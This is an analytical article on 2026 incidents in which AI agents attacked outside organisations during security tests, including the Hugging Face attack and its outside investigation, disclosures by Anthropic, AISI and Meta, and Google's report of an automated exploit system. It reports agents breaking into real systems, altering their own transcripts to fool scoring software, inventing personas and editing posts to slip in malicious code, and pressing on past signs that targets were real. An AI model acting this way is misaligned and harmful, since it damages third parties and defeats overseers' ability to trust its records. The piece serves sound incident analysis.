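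About 700 agents joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that they were among about 1,200 that had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Those figures dominated the coverage, and Platformer headlined its article *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*.

METR's figure of roughly 700 agents came from an AI model that read the transcripts and counted every agent that attacked Hugging Face's systems or clearly helped to, for example by looking online for exposed credentials. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that all of them had "directly attacked" the company, though some may never have touched a Hugging Face server. OpenAI gave no number in its own report, but according to the Washington Examiner it confirmed METR's. That is reassuring because OpenAI has the fullest records.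 However, OpenAI had also supplied the data and commented on the drafts, and it isn't clear that it made a separate count.

The report also gave evidence against the first explanation of the motive, which was theft of the test's solutions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* had repeated that explanation in July. The investigators had an AI model list the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several.

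| Reason for joining | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring software, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or other agents' records | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

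When the model had to choose one main reason for each agent, it chose the scoring software for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The first explanation therefore needs correcting but not rejecting, since 89 of the 100 agents were also looking for solutions or records. The two motives also overlap, because an agent might look for another agent's records to learn how the software had scored them. Wijk and colleagues found the motives often ambiguous and had no time to check the classifications carefully. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in August, but its account drew partly on their work, so it adds little independent support.

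### Who suggested Hugging Face

The investigators traced the idea of trying Hugging Face to an agent, not to anyone at OpenAI. As they understood it, the agent that had started the main message board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face on the morning of 9 July, thought it might be useful and asked whether other agents had a login. Another agent took up the search and found working credentials the next day. This is better evidence that the idea came from an agent than the absence of a human instruction, because it shows how the idea arose.

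Wijk and colleagues also described the agents' instructions, which OpenAI had not published. All or nearly all the agents had started with ExploitGym tasks. Under the instructions, they had to attack the assigned program through one specified flaw and would fail if they used any other method. This clearly limited their method, but without the full wording, readers can't tell whether OpenAI had also explicitly put other companies' systems off limits.

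The agents also took instructions from one another. One agent with an unusually large budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work traceable to it. This coordinator was not a main organiser of the attack on Hugging Face, but others were. So although probably no human directed the attack, many of the agents weren't acting entirely on their own initiative. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some situations, which might explain why they were so willing to follow orders. The investigators were not allowed to look into this.

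The investigators identified 533 agents that were already active on the board before the attack. More than 90% of them joined it, some perhaps only briefly. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to what was going on, but none did.

### Using one of the attackers to read the evidence

The transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 typical novels, according to Semafor. Three people could not read that in six days, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, to search the transcripts and write up what it found. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which they also had no time to check in full. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

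Wijk and colleagues caught some serious mistakes in the model's work. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and once invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They expected there were more errors they had not found. They thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that no human team could have done the work in the time available.

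GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious. When the investigators asked for a second opinion, another copy of the model suggested the first summary might have been too harsh. They found no instance of the model lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Perrigo (2026) wrote about the investigators' reliance on AI in the Time article *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

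The bias affects some findings more than others. A reader inclined to excuse the agents probably wouldn't exaggerate how many of them attacked Hugging Face or invent passages in which they admitted that the attack was out of scope, but it could easily miss attempts to deceive people. The investigators' finding that such attempts were rare and weak therefore deserves the most caution. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, and they had found nothing notable in their own search for severe deception, which was still under way.

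A different company's model might have made different mistakes. OpenAI was unlikely to want to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a downloadable model on its own machines, as Hugging Face had done with GLM-5.2. Wijk and colleagues did not say whether they had asked to use one.

### When the transcript itself is in doubt

Agents had deliberately altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, so the main findings don't depend on them. But 7% is probably too low. The search that produced it missed at least one alteration the investigators knew about from other work, and an earlier AI search for deception had missed the practice entirely.

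This weakens the case for trusting the log of an agent's actions over its explanations, as Yun and colleagues did. In the OpenAI case, the agents had tampered with the log but made no apparent effort to disguise their written reasoning, which sometimes revealed the tampering. An investigator can no longer assume that an automatically generated transcript is accurate, and needs to check that it agrees with a record the agent could not have reached, such as the victim's server logs.

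In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' reasoning about altering transcripts was always about fooling the automated scoring software. The Washington Examiner wrote that some models had tried to "cover their tracks", which readers could easily take to mean hiding from people. Fooling the software is a narrower kind of deception, but a false record can mislead a human reader even if it wasn't meant for one.

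The copy of the message board raises a similar problem, because agents could probably have changed or deleted old messages before OpenAI made the copy on 20 July. By 19 July, they had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the board. Wijk and colleagues thought such tampering unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to do it, but they could not check because they had no transcripts from those days.

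### What OpenAI decided

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The agreement listed seven questions, six of which resembled questions METR had recently proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

By one estimate, 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be beaten in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task looked for ways to cheat. This finding is important, but it also shifts some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

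The agreement left out several questions whose answers could have been more awkward for OpenAI:

- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern
- how it had arisen in training
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and repairs were adequate

The investigators therefore had nothing to say about the company's decision to restart the tests in July.

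The dates of the transcripts also kept the investigators from studying how the agents first came to use a message board. At the investigators' request, OpenAI shared one transcript from 26 June, in which an agent discovers that other agents are already using a board. OpenAI erased that board in early July, and the later transcripts show agents starting again from nothing on 8 July.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private version had contained more than a hundred. They paraphrased some of the others and marked the phrases they weren't sure they had understood, but readers can't check the paraphrases. In July, Hugging Face's Clem Delangue had publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' records (Ticong, 2026, *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces,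 $100M Compute*). OpenAI's technical report disclosed even less. The review *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* criticized it for containing "essentially no verbatim model reasoning".

The investigators state on the first page of their report that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the omissions they point out, so readers at least know where most of the gaps are. One gap is how OpenAI had trained the prototype, which might help explain its behavior.

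The most troubling limit on the investigation was the investigators' concern that their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents. They admitted that this had influenced their judgment during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI had also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators stood by their substantive conclusions, and there is no evidence that they suppressed any, but nobody else can tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher.

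The outside investigators also did not check OpenAI's account. They didn't see its technical report before publication, and their agreement didn't cover confirming the claims in that report or in the Black Hat talk. The two reports came out on the same day and told a similar story, so readers could easily mistake the investigators' report for an audit of OpenAI's.

### Was it independent?

The investigators put "independent" in their title, and the press mostly used the word too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called METR and Redwood "independent testing organizations".

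In online discussions of the report, some readers objected to calling the investigation "independent". They pointed out that OpenAI had chosen the dates, supplied the evidence and the software for reading it, kept the right to cut the text, and would decide whether to invite the same people next time. One argued that nobody in most other industries would call such an arrangement independent, and that OpenAI was getting credit for openness without giving up control. Another wanted AI companies to give outsiders the access and editorial freedom that US transport accident investigators have. Several of these critics praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

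A harsher objection was that the investigators should have withdrawn publicly once they learned that the agents had begun coordinating before the period they could study. Withdrawing would have made the point about access very clearly, but it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The public would not have had the number of agents, the explanation of how the agents came to choose Hugging Face, or the warning about altered transcripts.

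Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the full report that OpenAI's cooperation "sets an excellent precedent for independent investigation". In the full report, he and his colleagues explained that OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still going on, that its staff had answered their questions openly, and that it had provided more data when they asked. The two extra visits support this assessment. If OpenAI had wanted only a favourable headline, it could have stopped after the first visit, when the investigators had seen a minority of the evidence and couldn't say much about it.

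The report's contents are also evidence against a whitewash. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had been disappointed by OpenAI's report, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew, but he wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that "The METR report is different". In a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

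The critics are still right about the word. "Outside investigation" would have been a more accurate title, since the three investigators came from outside OpenAI but OpenAI decided how much access they had. They were free enough to examine what the agents did and why that they found a large gap in OpenAI's evidence and got it filled, but they were not free to investigate how OpenAI itself had behaved.

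## Further test incidents disclosed by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and Meta

Within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of 21 July 2026, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also disclosed that AI models had attacked outsiders during tests. AISI is a government body that examines new models for dangerous abilities. All three organisations were reporting their own failures, so they had more reason to leave things out than to exaggerate. Some of the incidents happened before the attack on Hugging Face, which complicates any claim that it was a first.

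### Anthropic's three cases, and a fourth

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and had found three break-ins by the next day. It disclosed them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, supplied the environments. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that there was no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

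- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find what it wanted on its fictional target, so it attacked a real company with almost the same name.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that Claude used to get into a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost contact with its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.

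Press accounts differ on how many organisations Claude broke into. ABC News' *'A concern to all'* (2026) said the models had hacked "another organization" in three separate attacks, but Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, correctly counted three companies. ABC's mistake may have arisen because Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of the six runs. The count of three leaves out the other systems that installed the malicious package.

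By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. It was still trying to contact the third, so its claim later in the same statement that "the affected organizations had not detected the activity" was too broad. PyPI's automatic checks caught the malicious package and removed it within an hour, but they could not identify the publisher as an AI.

Anthropic said only that the earliest of these incidents dated to April. The research model's attack probably came later, because in reasoning that Anthropic published, the model discussed whether the date was really June 2026.

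On 9 September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth break-in, which had happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its July search had missed the transcript, and staff found it in August while collecting material for METR. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise, but the command to quit didn't work. It tried to give up seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

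### What Claude believed

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. It argued that Claude had "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as part of a simulation. Forkast (2026) accepted that the set-up had failed but thought Claude's behaviour complicated the story.

In September Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Yun and colleagues had warned investigators about this mistake.

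Anthropic changed its mind after running experiments on the transcripts. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original agent's commands, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. The original agent had clearly recognised signs of a real system in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also replayed the moment before the agent committed to publishing the package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route.

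Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in a biased way. It found no sign that the model knew it was being dishonest.

Two other parts of the July account also look worse now. Anthropic had contrasted its case with OpenAI's partly by noting that its own newest model stopped by itself. When researchers replayed the transcript from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In July, Anthropic also said Opus 4.7 had stolen credentials and gained access to a database, but in September it added that the model had deleted a user's account.

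Outsiders can check some of this because Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, but it did not publish the others or name any victims. Its agreement with METR lets the investigators read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which OpenAI's agreement mostly did not allow.

### The UK institute's case

AISI caught its incident while it was happening. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff received an alert about data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped the tests within an hour. AISI disclosed the incident on 4 August in its *Incident Report* (2026), along with a longer technical report.

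The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had run a security exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took unauthorised actions on the live internet. AISI listed 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The activity started on 25 July, and AISI noticed it on 28 July, which is why ABC News's description of a "July 28 incident" gives the date of discovery.

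In the worst incident, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept the code, and when somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The case resembles Shambaugh's, but AISI wrote the agent's instructions and has its transcripts, so it doesn't have to estimate the odds that a person ordered the deception, and it said nobody had.

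Some of the people targeted were suspicious before AISI was. Besides the maintainer, a member of the public suspected the code was malicious and opened it only in an isolated environment. Nothing AISI published suggests that either of them knew a government test was responsible. AISI told GitHub before it told the public, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left on the site. The cleanup was sensible, but it also removed public traces that others could have compared with AISI's report.

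AISI wrote that this was "the first time we have seen" the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. This first claim is unusually modest because it covers only what AISI itself has observed, so an earlier case elsewhere would not refute it. ABC News was less careful, writing that Mythos 5 had "tricked" people and hacked into a system, whereas AISI said the attempts failed and its investigation had found no resulting harm.

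### Meta's case, and another from OpenAI

Meta provided the least evidence. The Information broke the story in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, which relied on unnamed sources. They identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1, and one said it had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta then confirmed that a mistake by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access. In a statement quoted in Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*, Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

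Fortune (2026) wrote that The Information published its report on a Thursday, which would be 6 August. But according to the news story quoted by Willison (2026), Meta confirmed the incident on Wednesday, and a letter from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) to Mark Zuckerberg also dates the disclosure to 5 August.

Meta's quoted statement omits the date of the attack, who discovered it and whether the victim had noticed. Rigsby wrote in *Meta AI Model Hacks External System During Security Test* that the company planned to publish a full account after its investigation. Rigsby also wrote that the activity was "confined to the evaluation environment", which can't be literally true of a break-in at another organisation.

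OpenAI had disclosed another case of its own on 4 August. Irregular had found that OpenAI's models, mistakenly given internet access, had broken into a real website with the same name as a fictional target, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). This might be the website that Opus 4.7 attacked, where it found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com" that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had created. Those agents could have been OpenAI's models, or simply Claude in the other three runs.

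### Breaking out, or using an open connection

ABC News noted that only the agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped a closed test. In the other cases, the models already had internet access. AISI had provided it deliberately so that its tests would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. At Irregular, it had been left on by mistake. Chan's headline was therefore wrong to say that Claude "broke out of its cage".

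All of these incidents are evidence that models will attack outsiders, but only the Hugging Face attack is also evidence that they can defeat the barriers around a test. Anthropic's models mostly succeeded with basic methods, such as trying weak passwords.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that the real problem was the supply of tests, because all four of Anthropic's cases came from one vendor, Irregular. Meta's case and OpenAI's second one also involved Irregular. The argument explains well how these six break-ins became possible, but not why the models kept going after seeing signs that their targets were real. It also doesn't apply to the AISI or Hugging Face incidents.

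### The first to happen and the first to be announced

The table lists the incidents in the order in which they happened, as far as anyone has published the dates.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | When it became public | Order of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outsider's machine | January | 9 September | 7th |
| Three other Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 30 July | 2nd |
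| OpenAI agents misuse Hugging Face users' accounts | 13 May | 26 August, with more on 16 September | 6th |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July, with OpenAI named on 21 July | 1st |
| Agents in AISI's test target outsiders | 25–28 July | 4 August | Joint 3rd |
| OpenAI models break into a website during Irregular's test | Not published | 4 August | Joint 3rd |
| Meta's model breaks into another company | Not published | 5 August | 5th |

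The May entry is only partly confirmed. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that agents had hijacked users' accounts and looked for flaws in the site. 凤凰网's *再添新线索：OpenAI失控智能体5月就已劫持Hugging Face用户账户* (2026), a Chinese account of the findings, reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found that agents had taken over two accounts and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers.

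OpenAI said it had already disclosed the events of 13 May in its August report, which described the theft of one user's credentials. It had also told Hugging Face privately about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller found. The misuse of an account is therefore well supported, but the claim that the agents were probing the site depends mainly on how the researchers interpreted the files. Neither the researchers nor OpenAI found any sign that this activity was part of the July attack.

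The earliest known incident, in which Claude broke into an outsider's machine, was the last to become public. It happened six months before Delangue called the Hugging Face attack "possibly the first of its kind" on 21 July, so he was right to qualify his claim. The evidence was in a transcript, but nobody at Anthropic had recognised it as a real attack at the time. The Anthropic cases do not affect OpenAI's narrower claim in August, about the first "automated agent collective" to attack without authorisation, because each of those attacks involved a single agent.

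Reference works can obscure when incidents happened. The AI Incident Database dates Anthropic's first three incidents to 30 July, the day the company disclosed them. Sorting its entries by that date would put all three after the Hugging Face attack.

January may not remain the earliest date either. Anthropic missed that case in its first search, and Meta's undated case could be older. Outside researchers also discover incidents. The research group Nightingale Collective found about 18,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a little-used German wiki, and in September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over the wiki as a message board (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

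### A sudden change, or a search through old records?

The incidents in the table happened between January and July, but six of the seven became public between 16 July and 26 August. The cluster of disclosures is therefore not evidence that models had suddenly started attacking outsiders. Anthropic found its cases because OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, and only after the tests had finished. AISI also began checking its old transcripts, and had scanned about 40,000 by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

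AISI's original discovery differs because an alarm went off during the test. It also gives some evidence that the likelihood of unauthorised action depends on the model. Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. But the nine runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used, and AISI traced most of the activity to a single agent. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended task.

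A gradual change during 2026 is plausible. Anthropic has run cybersecurity tests since February 2025, and its wider search found no case as serious as these before January 2026, though it has not said how far back that search went. Companies also kept adding new tests. Each run in which Claude broke into something involved 10 to 34 hours of work, and longer runs give a model more chances to stray from its task, even if its tendency to do so hasn't changed.

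Newer models are not always worse. In a simulation based on the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic thinks it made Mythos 5 worse by leaving out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The announcements therefore came when they did mostly because people were searching their records. The attacks themselves probably had more to do with particular models and badly controlled tests than with any sudden change in July.

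## Google's report of a fully automated attack, November 2026

The AI models that attacked outsiders during tests did so against the wishes of the organisations running them. In November 2026, however, Google reported that hostile hackers had deliberately set up an AI system to break into other people's computers unsupervised. Google made the claim in the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a quarterly report by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG). The edition of 16 November has the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". CyberScoop covered it the same day in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). According to the article, Google's analysts believed this was the first attack that AI had run end to end, "without a human in the loop at any stage of the intrusion", meaning without a person directing or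 approving what the system did while it was running.

Google called the system exploit_agent. It uses several LLMs to compare popular web software before and after a security update, work out which flaw the update fixed, and attack computers still running the old version.

### What was on the server

Google's researchers found exploit_agent on a staging server (a machine where attackers keep tools and stolen data) that somebody had left open to the internet, so they could examine the attackers' software. Sysdig had seen only the commands JADEPUFFER's agent sent.

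The code is the best available evidence that no human directed the attacks, because it can show whether the program ever waits for human approval. According to Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), exploit_agent could launch an attack without approval or further instructions. Earlier claimants had to infer autonomy from an attacker's speed. But like STM's advertising for the Kargu-2, the code is evidence only of what the system can do, so it doesn't establish that any particular attack ran without human direction. A record of one complete attack, from the software update to the break-in, would be much stronger evidence, but the press accounts don't mention one.

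The server also held data from victims, so somebody had almost certainly broken into at least one system. But exploit_agent may not have been responsible, because the same machine contained scripts that a person could have used to guess passwords and install webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) pointed out that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked. That number matters because exploits written by AI often fail. After the developers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reported that most of them didn't work and were probably AI-generated.

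Google calls the hackers Russian-speaking because the code contains comments in Russian. One, in the configuration file, is an instruction to enter the keys for the system's AI services "right here, not in the chat", according to *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026). Comments are as easy to fake as the header in Olympic Destroyer was. Even genuine comments show only what language somebody wrote in, not where that person lives or whether the same person ran the attacks. Information Age allowed for this by writing that a Russian speaker may have developed the system, operated it, or both.

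The comment about the keys also sounds like something a chatbot would tell the user it was writing the file for. If so, an LLM may have written the Russian, probably because its user wrote to it in Russian. Whoever wrote it, the comment shows that a person had to set up exploit_agent before it could run alone.

Records on the server are good evidence that the attacks were aimed at French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. They are weak evidence of who was behind the attacks, since criminals and governments might both want to get into a French media company. One script removed webshells left by rival attackers, which suggests an operator competing with others for the same badly maintained websites. That is more typical of criminals than of spies, though it doesn't rule out spies. Google named no group or state, and the published evidence would not have justified naming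 one.

The French targets also bear on how autonomous the attack was. Matthews wrote that the operator seemed particularly interested in these sites. If a person told exploit_agent to concentrate on France, a human chose at least the kind of victim, but if the system simply found more outdated software there, perhaps nobody chose to target French sites.

### From two steps to a whole attack

Google's claim of a first was narrower than most of the headlines. The company wrote that hackers had, for the first time, managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" without supervision. Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's four authors, was even more cautious, telling Information Age that this was "the first example that we identified" of an attacker using LLMs to find a flaw, write the code to exploit it and use that code to get into organisations.

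Her version limits the claim to what Google has seen, and the steps she listed end when the attacker gets in. She left out the earlier steps of renting the server and choosing the victims, and the later steps of searching the network and stealing data. Otto's phrase "at any stage of the intrusion" covers all of these steps unless "intrusion" means only the break-in.

*AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) kept to the steps Google had described, as did Riley's headline. Information Age's "no human input" went too far, since a person had at least entered the keys. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight*, went further. According to the article, no known AI model could previously carry out cyberattacks independently of human input, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face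 in July had already done so.

Google encouraged the view that the attack was fully automated. Its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the report, also promotes the company's AI Threat Defense product. Mancini's *Google* (2026), an article for The Hill, quotes a statement in which the company invited readers to imagine a hacker who never eats or sleeps, and said the attackers' systems worked "all without human involvement". But according to the same article, Google's analysts put the threat at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved. Both descriptions can fit a system that a person sets up and then leaves alone, but only if "without human involvement" refers to the period after the start.

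Google's report also counts 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that attackers exploited in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month in the earlier part of 2026. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the increase is not evidence of automated attacks, because exploit_agent works on flaws that the makers have already fixed. Riley reported that GTIG thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use LLMs on fixed flaws than to hunt for zero-days with them.

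### Why earlier attacks might not count

Each part of Google's wording excludes a well-known earlier case. The Hugging Face attack had no hostile hacker behind it, and people approved the break-ins in GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. In JADEPUFFER, the agent did not need to discover a flaw because the intruder used one that had been public for more than a year. The JADEPUFFER and Google firsts cover largely different parts of an attack, since JADEPUFFER's agent went on to destroy data and write a ransom note, while Google's claim stops at the break-in.

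Less famous cases are harder to rule out. Unit 42 recovered the record of a session on 7 May 2026 in which an agent running the DeepSeek model picked a known flaw and tried to exploit it. The researchers recovered no instructions from the operator beyond the initial task, but that does not prove there were none. The agent also used an exploit that somebody else had published. In July the security company Hunt.io found an agent exploring a Thai government network by itself (*Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, 2026), but that was only one phase of an attack.

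CloudSEK, another security company, described a group of agents that took tasks from their operator over Telegram and then ran "the full intrusion lifecycle unattended". This claim covers more steps than Google's, and CloudSEK based it on the agents' saved transcripts and the operator's command history, which are better evidence of what happened than code alone. Google's case might still differ narrowly because exploit_agent works out new attacks from software updates.

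The most serious rival to the attack Google reported began on 25 September. Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that a hacker sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and had nothing more to do after starting them. The agents got into about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins, for about $5,000 in AI costs. Forlini was retelling a Reuters story based on the work of outside researchers. This attack was hostile, successful and apparently unattended, and unlike the one Google reported, it has named victims.

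Forlini doesn't explain how the agents gained access. If they used known flaws and published exploits, Google can say that nobody had automated the discovery step before. Otherwise the order of events would matter, and the press accounts of Google's report don't give the date of exploit_agent's first successful attack.

Google had also described an attack in August through flaws in PaperCut, a print management program. According to Riley, researchers at the security company GreyNoise believe the attackers used LLMs to build exploits before hitting hundreds of organisations. It is unclear how far people directed that campaign.

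One good reason to take Google's claim seriously is that in September, after both JADEPUFFER and the Hugging Face attack, the company said it had not observed a fully autonomous, end-to-end attack in the wild (reported in eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*). Either Google didn't think those two cases qualified, or it was speaking only of what its own researchers had seen. Vanderlee's "that we identified" suggests the second. Either way, Google had been looking for such an attack and had been willing to report that it hadn't found one.

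### Google's earlier firsts

Google had announced two other firsts in the previous year. In November 2025 it reported PROMPTFLUX, a malicious program that asked Google's Gemini model to rewrite the program's code as it ran, along with related malware that called an LLM. The obvious objection was that PROMPTFLUX was an experiment and had not harmed anybody, and Google's own language largely supports this. Joyce, a vice-president at Google Threat Intelligence, wrote in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* that attackers were "experimenting" with such malware. In an update the following February, Google (2026) referred to "early indicators and offensive proofs of concept".

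The objection doesn't apply to LameHug, a program in the November 2025 report that Google calls PROMPTSTEAL. CERT-UA had already reported its use against Ukrainian targets that July, so Google was not the first to describe malware of this kind.

The second claim came in May 2026, when Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that the company had, for the first time, identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google said that its discovery may have prevented this. The May claim therefore concerned preparations for an attack, and it depended on Google's belief about how the exploit was written. The November 2026 claim is stronger on both points, because Google had the system that wrote the exploits and says that this system got into real organisations.

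### CyberStrikeAI and similar tools

Attackers were already using many similar systems when Google made its claim. On 27 October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) described three groups of attackers whose servers had been as open as exploit_agent's. TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, had published the research in Japanese four days earlier in *ARTEXだけではない* (2026) ("Not Only ARTEX"). The first group used CyberStrikeAI, a free program for testing an organisation's security.

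| When in 2026 | What the AI did | Known targets |
|---|---|---|
| A short period in October | 44 agents in CyberStrikeAI handled the work from searching for weaknesses to writing reports | At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan |
| 24 days in August and September | Helped a human attacker plan and build tools | Included a mapping server, which lost land records and email data |
| January to October | Helped an experienced attacker write tools and scripts | At least six campaigns, mostly against network equipment |

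TrendAI's researchers wrote that the most advanced platforms they found "automated the entire workflow", but they did not call this a first. Their evidence included CyberStrikeAI's reports on each organisation, which all had the same format and an index of evidence, and looked like a program's output rather than a person's notes. The 19 organisations had been "subjected to validation activity", meaning that the system checked whether their weaknesses were real, which does not establish that it broke into all 19. TrendAI didn't know which AI models the attackers had used.

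CyberStrikeAI had already appeared in a campaign against Fortinet security equipment, and it had competitors. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised on defending against attackers who used ARTEX and similar tools. Two weeks later, The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reported on an investigation covering the period since October. The word "likely" matters because an attack tool on a server doesn't show how much of the work its owner left to the AI. Google's November report described two more tools, CAIRN and PentAGI, which attackers had used against an American aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia. The report said these tools automated separate parts of an attack, so they don't support its claim about exploit_agent.

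So many people run such tools that someone may well have automated the same steps before exploit_agent's operator did. Google found exploit_agent because its server was exposed, and a more careful attacker would have left much less evidence.

### Few outside responses

Google's claim got much less scrutiny than Anthropic's espionage report, which had attracted many critics within days. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, accepted Google's finding in his comments to Information Age, but described it more cautiously than the magazine's headline did. He said the system was "set up to" turn a published fix into "an attempted break-in" with nobody directing the individual steps, wording that fits the evidence well. Politico, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, said the development could be a turning point. Neither Costello nor Politico claimed to have examined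 the server, so their comments don't confirm what was on it.

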